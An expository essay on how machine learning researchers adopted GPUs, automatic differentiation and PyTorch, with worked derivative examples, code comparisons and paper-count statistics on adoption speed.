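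A team that moved from Fisher vectors to a convolutional network in 2013 adopted the GPU as part of changing its method. Teams could adopt one without the other, as Amsterdam's support vector machine, the Los Angeles detector and Google's CPU-trained network show, but hardly any did. The series is therefore good evidence that researchers will buy and learn new hardware within a year when a winning method requires it. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they adopt hardware that only speeds up their existing method. The earlier experience with GPUs, from 2004 to 2011, suggests that they do so slowly.

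### Google's 16,000 cores

Google could afford GPUs, but in 2012 its researchers trained one of the largest networks in existence on CPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels identifying which pictures contained them. They trained a network with 1 billion weights to compress and reconstruct 10 million stills from YouTube videos, then looked for nodes that responded to particular objects. The best node for faces distinguished them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other nodes responded to cats and to human bodies.

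Training the network took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Google's DistBelief software split each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies on different parts of the data. The copies fetched current weights from a set of central servers and sent their corrections back, without waiting for one another.

Le's team knew about GPUs when it made this choice, since co-author Andrew Ng had worked with Raina on the GPU experiments of 2009. The difficulty was the size of the network. Its billion weights, at four bytes each, filled 4 GB, more than either of AlexNet's cards could hold, and splitting a network over several machines made data transfer a bottleneck. In an example from *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), a GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute the corrections for 250 million weights, but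 copying the resulting gigabyte to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least 8 seconds. Most of the GPU's speed would be wasted during each transfer.

Coates, Ng and colleagues at Stanford removed the bottleneck with Infiniband, a much faster kind of connection that supercomputers use. They put four GPUs in each server, assigned each GPU one region of the images, and wrote software to fetch the values each GPU needed from its neighbours. With three servers, they could train networks of about a billion weights in a couple of days. They repeated the face experiment on a similar test, and the best node in a network of 1.8 billion weights reached 88% accuracy.

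They trained a network of more than 11 billion weights in about three days using all 16 servers. It was slightly worse than the smaller network at detecting faces, bodies and cats. By 2013 GPUs had made networks of this size affordable, but this group hadn't found a good use for the extra size.

*Accelerating Understanding* (Oberlin, 2014), a talk by an Nvidia executive, put Google's cluster at $5 million and 600 kilowatts, and three GPU servers at $33,000 and 4 kilowatts, about 150 times less on both measures. These figures come from a vendor and leave out the programmers' time, and Google presumably also used its machines for other work. But even if the comparison were wrong by a factor of ten, the GPU system would still have been far cheaper, and a university laboratory could afford $33,000. Coates and colleagues thought that most researchers in the field did not have access to resources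 on Google's scale.

Google nonetheless trained its 2014 contest winner with DistBelief on CPUs, probably because it already had the machines and software that spread the work across them automatically. Moving to GPUs would have meant redoing that software to save money the company didn't need to save. A laboratory starting from nothing had no such software to redo and more need to save money. The best-equipped group in a field may generally have the least reason to adopt a cheap new tool early, but this is only one case.

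### From CUDA code to libraries

The Stanford replication also shows that fast GPU code was still hard to write in 2013. The team included Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia researcher who had run support vector machines on GPUs five years earlier, but the first version of their most important routine reached only 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Each node in their network took input from only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zeros, and the standard routines for such matrices were slow. The team changed the network by grouping the nodes into blocks, with every node in a block connected to the same patch. This turned the work into many ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to about 700 to 900 billion operations per second on the same kind of card. Few researchers could have done this work or would have wanted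 to redo it for the next generation of chips.

Most people avoided the problem by using someone else's code. Krizhevsky released the program behind AlexNet, including its optimised GPU routines, as cuda-convnet, according to Packt's *The relationship between Caffe and Caffe2*. A team that wanted to try convolutional networks could then start from a program that had just won the contest, and by 2013 it was familiar enough for others to compare their systems with it. A group from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities advertised its own system as 30 to 40% faster than cuda-convnet on one GPU. Researchers at Berkeley entered a close copy of AlexNet in the 2013 contest, mainly to promote decaf, their free reimplementation of it. Its 19.2% error rate put it in the middle of the table that year, but would have beaten every team except Toronto in 2012.

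Even with shared programs, each framework's developers still had to tune its GPU code. Torch, Theano and Caffe all had their own routines for convolutions, and someone had to rework them whenever Nvidia changed the design of its chips. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) presented a library that spared them this work. The team came from Nvidia, Baidu and Berkeley, and included Catanzaro, who was by then at Baidu.

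cuDNN's main routine refines unrolling, Chellapilla and colleagues' method of turning a convolution into one large matrix multiplication. Unrolling wastes memory because it repeats each value in the image for every position the value can take inside a filter (a convolutional layer's small set of shared weights). An 11-by-11 filter can require 121 copies of a value. GPUs have little memory to spare, so cuDNN never stores the whole unrolled matrix. It assembles one small tile at a time in the chip's fast memory and multiplies it while fetching the data for the next.

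cuDNN's speed gain over existing code was modest. Averaged over five typical layers, it ran at between 0.8 and 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, the successor to Krizhevsky's program, depending on how many images the GPU processed at once. Putting cuDNN into Caffe made a standard network 36% faster. Its larger benefit was saving labour. Chetlur and colleagues noted that programmers could now train a standard convolutional network "without writing any parallel code". The same library also reached a larger fraction of peak speed on a card with Nvidia's newer chip design than on an older card, without the user retuning anything. In Caffe, researchers described the network layer by layer in a text file, and the cuDNN layers directly replaced the old ones.

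The cuDNN paper appeared in October 2014, when nearly all contest teams already used GPUs, so the library can't have caused the 2013 jump in GPU use. Krizhevsky's code and the reimplementations of AlexNet could have. cuDNN more likely helped later adopters, and it meant they didn't need to know anything about the hardware.

Some of those people needed hardly any GPU training. In ImageNet's 2014 results, one team lists pretrained networks that it had obtained, along with Caffe. Milakov describes a contest to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The winner took a network trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer on the contest photographs, and had an error rate of 1.1%. Milakov trained his own network only on the contest photographs and came fifth, with an error rate of 1.9%. A researcher who reuses a network in this way depends on GPU training that somebody else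 did, so it isn't obvious whether an adoption count should include her.

### Speech and other fields

Speech recognition researchers were the other early users of GPUs. They had begun to use neural networks for the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that estimates which speech sound a short stretch of audio represents. Milakov notes that these networks usually had fully connected layers. That made them easier to move to a GPU than image networks, because the matrix routines in the CUDA toolkit were enough, so speech researchers didn't have to wait for good convolution code. Chetlur and colleagues cite three papers on GPU training for speech. Oberlin reported that Baidu, the Chinese search company, was training on 10 billion speech examples, with runs of weeks to months on clusters of GPUs. These sources don't give the share of speech researchers using GPUs at any date, so there is no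 takeover time to compare with the one for ImageNet.

There is even less evidence about the rest of machine learning. Oberlin listed recommendation engines, clustering and database queries among the commercial uses of GPUs, which shows that some companies had gone beyond images and sound by 2014. He also reported that Nvidia's developer conference that year had 10 recorded talks on machine learning and AI and 11 on computer vision, compared with 24 on computational physics, 14 on finance and 13 on molecular dynamics. Talks at a vendor's conference are a poor measure of use, but machine learning was clearly not yet the main reason people programmed GPUs.

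Researchers in other areas probably adopted GPUs when neural networks displaced their existing methods, as happened in vision. If so, the dates would differ by area, and 2013 would be too early for most of them. Researchers whose work didn't involve large networks had little use for a GPU in 2014, as was true of the Fisher vector teams in 2012.

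## Automatic differentiation, from known technique to default tool

Training a neural network requires a derivative for every weight, which measures how much the error changes when that weight changes slightly. Together, these derivatives are called the gradient. GPUs made gradients faster to compute, but someone still had to work out the formulas and program them. Automatic differentiation removes that work by applying the chain rule to each elementary operation a program executes, which gives exact derivatives. The version that suits machine learning dates from 1970 or 1980, depending on who is credited, but most of the field ignored it until the 2010s.

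### How reverse mode works

Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, work through the function

$$y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$$

at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. A computer evaluates it in five small steps:

| Step | Operation | Value | Change in $y$ per unit change in this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $\ln x_1$ | 0.6931 | 1 |
| $b$ | $x_1 x_2$ | 10 | 1 |
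| $c$ | $\sin x_2$ | −0.9589 | −1 |
| $d$ | $a + b$ | 10.6931 | 1 |
| $y$ | $d - c$ | 11.6521 | 1 |

The program first runs normally, filling in the values from top to bottom and storing them. It then fills in the last column from bottom to top. $y$ changes one for one with itself, so its entry is 1. $y = d - c$, so the entry for $d$ is 1 and the entry for $c$ is −1. The entries for $a$ and $b$ are also 1, since $d = a + b$.

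That leaves the inputs. $x_1$ affects $y$ through $a$ and through $b$. The derivative of $\ln x_1$ is $1/x_1$, or 0.5, and the derivative of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, or 5. $x_2$ affects $y$ through $b$ and $c$. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = 1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 5 = 5.5, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} = 1 \times 2 + (-1) \times \cos 5 = 1.7163.$$

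The computer can calculate the derivative without writing down a formula for the whole thing. It needs only the derivative of each elementary operation, which a programmer supplies once, and the values from the first run. One backward pass produces the derivatives with respect to all the inputs, whether there are two or, as in AlexNet, 60 million.

Automatic differentiation also has a forward mode, which carries derivatives from the inputs to the output. It is easier to understand, but each pass gives the derivatives with respect to only one input, so AlexNet would need 60 million passes for a single gradient. Reverse mode needs less than six times as much arithmetic as the function itself, and typically two to three times, according to the 2018 version of *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, a survey Baydin, Pearlmutter and Radul first issued in 2015. In *Evaluating ∇f(x) is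 as fast as f(x)*, Vieira writes that people in machine learning perhaps don't emphasise this result enough.

The drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. A program can reduce this by keeping only some of the values and recomputing the rest when it needs them. Baydin and colleagues cite a case where this saved up to 95% of the memory but increased computing time by a third.

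### Three other ways to get a derivative

For a function this short, a student can derive the formulas by hand. They are $1/x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - \cos x_2$, and they give the same 5.5 and 1.7163. The results are exact and the code can be fast. But the work grows with the size of the model, and a mistake in the algebra or the code produces wrong derivatives without any error message.

Finite differences require no algebra. The researcher changes one input slightly, runs the function again, and divides the change in the output by the change in the input. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises $y$ by 0.054988, which gives a derivative of 5.4988 instead of 5.5. A smaller step reduces this error, but if the step is too small, the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses digits to rounding. The method also needs at least one extra run of the function per input, which makes it too slow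 for training large models. Researchers do use it to test derivatives they have programmed by hand.

Baydin and colleagues timed finite differences against both modes of automatic differentiation on a standard test function from chemistry:

| Time for the gradient, relative to the function itself | 1 variable | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 1.1 | 28.6 |
| Forward mode | 1.3 | 7.7 |
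| Reverse mode | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Reverse mode is the slowest method for one variable and by far the fastest for fifty. These timings come from the researchers' own library, DiffSharp. Another tool would give somewhat different figures, but the pattern follows from the methods themselves.

The remaining method is symbolic algebra, in which software such as Mathematica applies the rules of calculus to a formula and returns another formula, which can be enormous. The survey's example starts with $x$ and repeatedly replaces the current expression $l$ with $4l(1-l)$. After three replacements, the expression is a single product that fits on one line, but its unsimplified derivative is a sum of four long products that share many factors. Specialists call this growth "expression swell". Automatic differentiation avoids it by storing and reusing the number each step produces.

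Symbolic software also needs a closed formula to start from, whereas many programs contain loops and conditions. Automatic differentiation can handle both because, once a program has run, each loop is a sequence of operations and each condition has been evaluated as true or false.

### Backpropagation as a special case

Neural network researchers had used the chain rule in this way since the 1980s, under the name backpropagation. Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 6*, break a network with a single node into elementary operations. The node has one input $x$, a weight $w$ and a constant $b$, and the error $L$ compares its output $p$ with the target $t$:

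$$z = wx + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-t)^2.$$

Going backwards from $L$, the halving and the squaring together contribute a factor of $p - t$. The four operations that turn $z$ into $p$ (change the sign, exponentiate, add one, invert) contribute $p(1-p)$, and the multiplication $wx$ contributes $x$. The result is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-t)\,p(1-p)\,x.$$

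For example, with $x = 2$, $w = 0.5$, $b = -1$ and $t = 1$, $z$ is 0, $p$ is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.25, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error.

This is the formula that textbooks derive for backpropagation. In a deeper network, each layer receives such numbers from the layer above it, multiplies them by its own derivatives, and passes the products down. Backpropagation is therefore reverse mode applied to programs that compute a neural network's error. A researcher who programs it by hand works out the formulas for her particular network, while an automatic tool can start from any program built from operations it supports. Students in Grosse's University of Toronto course first code backpropagation for a particular network as an assignment, then learn how to build a library that saves them from writing derivatives again (*CSC321 Lecture 10*).

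### From 1970 to "underused, if not unknown"

Automatic differentiation was a known technique with a working implementation by 1980. The ideas behind it go back to the 1950s, and Wengert published the forward mode in 1964. Baydin and colleagues report that researchers often cite Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the first published description of reverse mode. They credit Speelpenning with the first truly automatic implementation, in 1980. His software took a program in a general-purpose language and produced code for its derivatives. *Automatic Differentiation* (2016), a set of lecture slides, also credits Speelpenning with reverse mode.

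Automatic differentiation became an established tool in fluid dynamics, nuclear engineering and atmospheric science, where engineers and scientists want to know how the result of a long simulation depends on its inputs. Their software included ADIFOR for Fortran and ADIC for C, which Argonne National Laboratory described in 1996 and 1997, and a Fortran tool from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, described in 1998. By then, a meteorologist could use such a tool to turn an existing simulation into a version that also computed derivatives.

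Neural network researchers meanwhile kept reinventing backpropagation, a special case of automatic differentiation. Werbos described the method in 1974 and Parker in 1985, and Rumelhart's group made it famous in 1986. The group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and hardly anyone appreciated Werbos's work until Parker came across it.

At least one group in the field had the general method early. Bottou and LeCun's SN, a system for simulating neural networks, combined automatic differentiation with a general-purpose programming language in 1988, and its successor Lush did the same in 2002. But few others used the technique. The surveys by Baydin and his co-authors cite scattered cases, such as a 1998 paper on training large networks and a 2008 project that used it to align medical images on a GPU six times as fast as with finite differences. In a 2009 blog post,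 the machine learning researcher Justin Domke called automatic differentiation "criminally underused".

Five years later, Baydin and Pearlmutter still described the technique as "underused, if not unknown" in machine learning. The 2015 survey repeats the phrase, although its abstract also lists recent adoption as a topic. The 2018 version instead says that researchers in the two fields had been largely unaware of each other's work "until very recently", and describes general-purpose automatic differentiation as undergoing "ongoing adoption" in machine learning.

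These statements are weaker evidence than the contest counts for GPUs, because the authors specialise in automatic differentiation, wanted more people to use it, and didn't count users in any year. They also counted a tool only if it could differentiate more or less any program. By 2014 many researchers already trained networks without deriving gradients, because they used libraries whose developers had done it for them, so whether they had adopted automatic differentiation depends on the definition.

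### The tools that ended the lag

Between about 2010 and 2015, several frameworks took over the derivation of gradients, though they automated different amounts of it:

| Tool | What the researcher writes | Where the derivatives come from |
|---|---|---|
| Theano | A formula, built up as a graph in Python | The library transforms the graph |
| Torch7 | A network assembled from ready-made layers, in the language Lua | A hand-written routine in each layer |
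| Caffe | A list of layers in a text file | A hand-written routine in each layer |
| Autograd | An ordinary Python function | The library records each operation as it runs |
| Chainer | An ordinary Python program | The library records each operation as it runs |
| TensorFlow | A graph, built up in Python | The library adds the derivative steps to the graph |

In Torch7 and Caffe, each layer had two hand-written routines, one to compute its output and one to pass derivatives backwards. The library automated only the calling of these routines in the right order. Researchers could build a network from existing layers without working out any derivatives, but anyone who invented a new kind of layer had to derive and program its gradient, as in the 1980s.

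Theano went further, because users could build a new formula from basic operations and ask for its gradient. The library also optimised the resulting graph and compiled it for the GPU. The survey by Baydin and colleagues classes Theano as a hybrid rather than as general-purpose automatic differentiation, because its developers told them it used a highly optimised form of symbolic differentiation. Users would hardly have noticed the difference, but they would have found mistakes hard to trace, and loops and conditions awkward to write in Theano's own small language.

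Autograd, a small Python package from a Harvard research group called HIPS, removed that restriction. The user writes the error as a normal Python function, with any loops and conditions, and the package records the numerical operations as they happen. It then goes through the record backwards, as in the worked example above. Chainer, which Tokui and colleagues described in 2015, did the same in a full neural network framework. Twitter's researchers wrote a version of Autograd for Torch, and PyTorch later took the same approach.

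Google released TensorFlow as open source in November 2015, according to *A Tour of TensorFlow* (2016). Its approach was closer to Theano's than to Autograd's, so it was not the most flexible way to get a gradient. But it offered automatic gradients in a product backed by a very large company, along with tools for visualising a network and running it on many machines. By October 2017 it had 74,463 stars on GitHub, against 20,858 for Caffe, 7,171 for Theano and 3,063 for Chainer (Mahmud, Kaiser and Hussain, *Deep Learning in Mining Biological Data*, 2020). Many people besides researchers give stars, but a lead this large after less than two years is still meaningful evidence of adoption.

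Mahmud and colleagues also report a count that is closer to research practice. It covers about 2,000 papers that authors submitted in March 2017 to arXiv's sections on machine learning, vision, language and related subjects, and it looks for the names of frameworks in the text. The most frequently mentioned were, in order, TensorFlow, PyTorch, Caffe, Keras, Torch and Theano. (Keras is a simpler interface that ran on top of Theano or TensorFlow.)

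PyTorch's second place is suspicious because the framework had been public for only about two months, hardly long enough for experiments to turn into papers. Mahmud and colleagues took the count from an earlier source, and an error may have been introduced along the way. The rest of the ranking is plausible. Users of all six frameworks could train standard networks without deriving gradients themselves, so that part of the change was well advanced by early 2017. But Caffe and Torch, which relied on hand-written layers, were still among the six, so the move to fully automatic gradients was probably incomplete.

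A popularity ranking doesn't show adoption shares, so it can't give a takeover time to compare with the 1.3 years for GPUs among ImageNet teams. The available lags run from the invention to the release of a popular tool. TensorFlow came out 45 years after Linnainmaa's description, 35 years after Speelpenning's implementation and 27 years after SN.

### Why it took so long

Baydin and colleagues attribute much of the slow adoption to two communities not talking to each other. The repeated reinvention of backpropagation is good evidence of this. The name "automatic differentiation" made the problem worse because it suggests symbolic algebra or finite differences, and researchers who knew the faults of those methods could easily assume that this one shared them.

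Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. Bottou and LeCun were well-known neural network researchers and had the method working in 1988, so their colleagues could have heard about it without reading engineering journals. And when adoption finally came, only a few framework developers had to know about automatic differentiation, because everyone else could just install the framework. By 2018, frameworks were computing gradients for nearly everyone who trained a network, yet people still confused automatic with symbolic differentiation, according to that year's survey.

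The quality of the tools seems to have mattered more. The 2016 slides jokingly describe the existing software as "valve-age" implementations in FORTRAN-77, a language few machine learning researchers used. Tools for C and C++ did exist, but the joke probably conveys how the software looked to an outsider. In 2014, Baydin and Pearlmutter could point to better research compilers, but they conceded that these were not yet available in production-quality systems.

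Automatic differentiation could also be slow. Recording every operation takes time, and if each operation is a single multiplication, a careless implementation can easily make the program ten times slower. Neural networks spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, which the tool can record as one operation each, so the overhead is small compared with the arithmetic. A simple design like Autograd's therefore worked well for the large networks that researchers were training by 2015, though it would have been a poor choice for a weather simulation.

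Hand derivation was also less of a burden than its critics imply, at least for neural networks. A standard network repeats a few kinds of layer, and the formulas for those were in textbooks after 1986. A researcher who only changed the number of layers or nodes had nothing new to derive. Caffe supports this explanation, since it became one of the most popular frameworks with derivatives that people had written by hand for each type of layer. The explanation fits less well outside neural networks. Baydin and Pearlmutter describe researchers spending considerable effort on the derivatives of each new model, and many of those researchers could have benefited from an automatic tool much earlier.

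Models became more varied from 2014, when researchers began to publish networks that read from and write to a separate memory, or that contain differentiable stacks and queues. Others combined networks with elaborate probability models. Blondel (2021), in *Automatic differentiation*, argues that deriving gradients by hand quickly becomes infeasible for complex models, and that each change to the model means doing it again. The timing is consistent with more varied models driving the adoption of automatic differentiation, but the causation may run in both directions. Theano already existed when the new models appeared, and researchers may have tried stranger designs because they no longer had to derive the gradients. The 2018 survey gives examples of this from probabilistic modelling, where several new libraries depended on gradients from Theano, TensorFlow or PyTorch.

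On balance, the evidence suggests that adoption took so long because researchers lacked a suitable tool and could manage without one. The separation of the communities helps to explain why nobody built the tool sooner. In Griliches's terms for hybrid corn, most of the 45 years was a lag in availability, and the lag in acceptance after Theano and TensorFlow was a matter of years. SN and Lush count against this view, because they were available but did not spread. However, few people trained neural networks at the time, and using either tool meant working in an unfamiliar programming language. Neither could offer an easy way to use a GPU from Python, which is what drew people to Theano and TensorFlow.

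That last point also suggests that few researchers chose automatic differentiation for its own sake. They wanted a framework that ran networks on a GPU, and the gradients came with it. The ImageNet contest showed how much GPUs helped, but no contest did the same for automatic differentiation. It's hard to see how one could have, because a correct gradient is the same whether a person or a program derives it. Automatic differentiation saves researchers time rather than lowering the error rate.

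### What it removed from the working week

Suppose a researcher wants to replace $\sin x_2$ in the function above with $\sin(x_1 x_2)$. By hand, both derivatives change:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{x_1} + x_2 - x_2\cos(x_1 x_2), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} = x_1 - x_1\cos(x_1 x_2).$$

She has to work out the derivatives by hand, program them, check them against finite differences, and look for the mistake if the two disagree. With automatic differentiation, she edits one term and runs the program. This saves a few minutes for this function, but it could save days for a model with a dozen interacting parts. Without it, she would have to repeat the work each time an idea failed and she wanted to try a variation.

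Nobody seems to have measured how many hours automatic differentiation saved, so any estimate is a guess, and the saving must have varied a great deal between people. Researchers who invented new models no longer had to derive gradients by hand, which was one of the most tedious parts of the job. Those who trained standard networks in Caffe gained almost nothing from general-purpose automatic differentiation. The time saved on debugging may have mattered as much as the time saved on algebra, because a network with a slightly wrong gradient often still learns, only less well, and its author can't easily tell whether the cause is a bug or a bad idea.

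Automatic differentiation tools still left researchers some work. A tool differentiates the program as written, so if the program approximates a function crudely, the derivative may be less accurate than the approximation. Formulas that are correct on paper can also overflow or lose precision on a computer. Autograd therefore lets users supply their own derivative for a function when they know a better formula, and anyone who writes a new GPU routine usually has to write the backward version too. Researchers also had to learn to manage the memory that reverse mode needs, which often limits how large a network they can train on a GPU.

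## The move from TensorFlow to PyTorch

When Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017, most TensorFlow users already didn't have to derive gradients by hand. PyTorch also computed gradients automatically, ran on the same GPUs, and trained networks that were no more accurate. Its main advantage was that programs were easier to write and debug. Researchers still switched quickly, and PyTorch overtook TensorFlow at the leading conferences about two years after its release. It took almost seven years to do so on Kaggle, where a much wider group of people share code and compete at data analysis.

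### The same loop in two frameworks

TensorFlow originally used a static graph, which means that the programmer describes the whole computation first and the framework runs it afterwards. PyTorch uses eager execution, in which each line runs at once, like ordinary Python. A loop that doubles a number until it passes 100 shows the difference. In PyTorch it looks like this:

```python
x = torch.tensor(3.0)
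while x < 100:
    x = x * 2
    print(x)
```

The program prints 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192. In the first version of TensorFlow, the same loop looks like this:

```python
x = tf.constant(3.0)
y = tf.while_loop(lambda v: v < 100,
                  lambda v: v * 2,
                  [x])
print(y)                    # describes a node in the graph
with tf.Session() as sess:
    print(sess.run(y))      # 192.0
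```

The two `lambda` lines define the loop's condition and its body. TensorFlow uses them to add operations to the graph, and computes nothing until the call to `sess.run`. The first `print` therefore shows the name and type of a node instead of a number. An ordinary Python `while` would stop with an error, because Python can't decide whether to continue the loop until `x` has a value. A researcher who wants to see 6, 12 and 24 as the loop runs has to add a printing operation to the graph.

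This matters most when a network with dozens of steps produces a wrong number partway through. A PyTorch user can add a `print` line at any point, or pause the program there with Python's standard debugger and inspect the values. In his 2019 article for The Gradient, Horace He gave this as an example of PyTorch's simplicity and described debugging in TensorFlow as much trickier.

The static graph had advantages too. The framework could examine the whole computation before running it and, in principle, rearrange it to run faster. It could also run the finished graph on a phone or a server without Python. TensorFlow also handled some chores that PyTorch left to the user. According to the primer *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow*, PyTorch users had to clear the old gradients before each training step and copy the network to the GPU.

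### What PyTorch's designers wanted

In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) give four principles behind the library's design. They wanted it to feel like the rest of Python and to work with the usual plotting, debugging and data tools. They put researchers first by keeping complications inside the library. They would give up 10% of speed for a much simpler interface, but not 100%. And they preferred a simple, slightly incomplete library to a comprehensive one that was hard to maintain, because the time they saved could go into new features as the field changed.

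Few of the ideas in PyTorch were new. Chainer had already offered eager execution, and Autograd had popularised recording operations in order to differentiate them. Paszke and colleagues claimed to have combined these ideas without losing much speed. Python is a slow language, but in PyTorch it only has to queue operations for the GPU, and it can add more while the GPU works through them. In one example the GPU took about three times as long to carry out the operations as the CPU took to queue them, so Python's slowness added almost no time.

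PyTorch's developers compared the training speed of six frameworks on six networks, although some frameworks ran only part of the test. PyTorch was always within 17% of the fastest. It was 6% faster than TensorFlow on ResNet-50, a common image network, and more than twice as fast on MobileNet, a smaller one. The developers ran these tests themselves, and Horace He considered it unclear whether PyTorch was faster in general. Both frameworks passed most of the arithmetic to the same Nvidia libraries, including cuDNN, so neither could easily gain a large lead. It was probably enough for researchers that PyTorch wasn't noticeably slower.

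### The change at five conferences

The best data are Horace He's counts of conference papers that mention each framework. He disclosed that he had spent the summer of 2019 as an intern on a PyTorch team, and said he had collected the data independently. The table gives his counts for five conferences, with shares and takeover times calculated from them. CVPR covers computer vision, NAACL and ACL cover language, and ICLR and ICML cover machine learning in general.

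| Conference | PyTorch / TensorFlow papers, 2018 | PyTorch / TensorFlow papers, 2019 | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2019 | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 82 / 116 | 280 / 125 | 41% | 69% | 3.8 years |
| NAACL | 12 / 34 | 66 / 21 | 26% | 76% | 2.0 years |
| ACL | 26 / 34 | 103 / 33 | 43% | 76% | 3.1 years |
| ICLR | 24 / 54 | 70 / 53 | 31% | 57% | 4.0 years |
| ICML | 23 / 40 | 69 / 53 | 37% | 57% | 5.4 years |
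| All five | 167 / 278 | 588 / 285 | 38% | 67% | 3.6 years |

At NAACL, for example, the log-odds rose by 2.19 in one year, from $\ln(12/34) = -1.04$ to $\ln(66/21) = 1.15$. Going from a 10% share to a 90% share requires a rise of 4.39, which would take 4.39 / 2.19 = 2.0 years at that rate.

PyTorch's share passed one half between the 2018 and 2019 meetings at all five conferences. The fitted date for this crossing, with the five conferences combined, is around the end of 2018, about two years after PyTorch's release. Researchers must have switched frameworks somewhat earlier, since they had to run experiments and write papers before the conferences.

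The takeover time was about 2.6 years for the two language conferences combined and about 4.6 years for the two general ones. Language researchers may have had more to gain from switching. Sentences vary in length and structure, so networks that process them often need loops and conditions, which were awkward to write as a static graph. The general conferences also publish a lot of work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's widely used collection of reference programs for it was written for TensorFlow, so switching may have taken those researchers more work.

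These explanations could be right, but the differences may also be partly due to chance. NAACL and ACL cover the same subject and met within weeks of each other in 2018, yet PyTorch's share was 26% at NAACL and 43% at ACL. The NAACL share is based on only 12 PyTorch papers. If we treat each year's papers as a random sample of the work people might have submitted, sampling error alone means the takeover time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.2 years at NAACL and from 3 to 23 years at ICML. Even if all five conferences had been changing at the same rate, a spread as wide as the one in the table would occur about one time in nine.

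PyTorch's share of ICML papers apparently didn't follow an S-curve. The fitted curve, extended backwards, puts the share at 10% around the middle of 2016, half a year before anyone could download PyTorch. The early rise must have been steeper than the rise from 2018 to 2019, possibly because users of Torch, the older framework in Lua, moved to PyTorch as soon as it appeared. The figure of 3.6 years for the five conferences together therefore describes only the pace in 2018 and 2019.

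### Checking against arXiv

Paszke and colleagues also measured adoption by counting how many arXiv papers mentioned PyTorch each month from January 2017, compared with seven other frameworks, including TensorFlow, Keras and Caffe. They counted a framework once per paper, however often its name appeared. They published the result as a chart without a table of values, and it isn't entirely clear what the percentages refer to. According to the text, they are PyTorch's share of all framework mentions, but according to the caption, they are the share of papers mentioning PyTorch among those that mention any framework.

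PyTorch's share depends heavily on how papers that mention both frameworks are counted. Suppose that four papers mention only PyTorch, two mention only TensorFlow and four mention both. Horace He left papers that mentioned both out of his trend lines, which would give PyTorch 4 out of 6, or 67%. Counting every mention would give it 8 out of 14, or 57%. Counting the papers that mention PyTorch at all would give 8 out of 10, or 80%.

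According to Gradient Flow, the number of arXiv papers mentioning PyTorch grew by 194% between the first half of 2018 and the first half of 2019. At the five conferences Horace He tracked, it grew by 252%. In both counts, PyTorch use among researchers roughly tripled in a year, though the counts differ on how common it was.

### Converts and newcomers

Across the five conferences, the number of TensorFlow papers only went from 278 to 285, while the number of PyTorch papers went from 167 to 588. These totals alone don't show whether any TensorFlow users switched. PyTorch could have gained its lead from newcomers, as GPUs largely did in the ImageNet contest.

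Data on individual authors rule this out. In *PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2023*, an article he wrote for a speech-recognition company and later updated, O'Connor (2021) reports on authors who used either framework in both 2018 and 2019. Of those who used TensorFlow in 2018, 55% had moved to PyTorch a year later, while 85% of those who used PyTorch in 2018 stayed with it. The remaining 15% presumably moved to TensorFlow.

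Applying these rates to the 2018 share at the five conferences gives

$$0.85 \times 37.5\% + 0.55 \times 62.5\% = 66\%,$$

which is almost exactly the 67% that PyTorch reached in 2019. Returning authors would therefore have produced nearly the whole change in share without any newcomers. The newcomers must have chosen PyTorch about as often as the returning authors did. The number of TensorFlow papers held steady because the conferences were growing, and roughly a third of the new authors still picked TensorFlow.

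This calculation is rough, since it applies percentages of authors to shares of papers, and the two datasets may not cover the same conferences. It also counts a professor whose name appears on her students' papers as having switched when a new student prefers PyTorch, even if she writes no code herself. Still, more than half of the authors who had used TensorFlow switched within a year, and it's unlikely that professors account for all of them. Many people must have learned a second framework when they already had one that worked well.

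The same rates also suggest why PyTorch's share might level off. If 55% of TensorFlow users kept switching to PyTorch each year and 15% of PyTorch users kept switching to TensorFlow, PyTorch's share would settle at 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.15), or 79%, because equal numbers would then be switching each way. A small, steady flow back to an old tool is enough to keep a new one from replacing it completely. O'Connor's chart of eight leading publication venues shows PyTorch rising from about 7% of the papers that use either framework to almost 80%. The match is probably a coincidence, since the rates are unlikely to have stayed constant.

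### Why researchers preferred PyTorch

Horace He attributed the move partly to easier debugging and partly to PyTorch's interface, which he thought was better designed and more stable than TensorFlow's. TensorFlow's recommended way to build a network had changed from `layers` to `slim`, then to `estimators`, then to `tf.keras`. Each change made older examples less useful and forced users to relearn something, so even those who stayed with TensorFlow had to do some of the relearning that switching would have required.

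Researchers also had reasons to choose PyTorch because other people used it. Once most researchers used PyTorch, a student looking for code to build on was more likely to find it in PyTorch. Authors who wanted others to use their code had a reason to write it in PyTorch too, and a new collaborator probably knew PyTorch already. In his view, even Google was trying to hire researchers who preferred its rival's framework, and its own researchers risked losing touch with the rest of the field.

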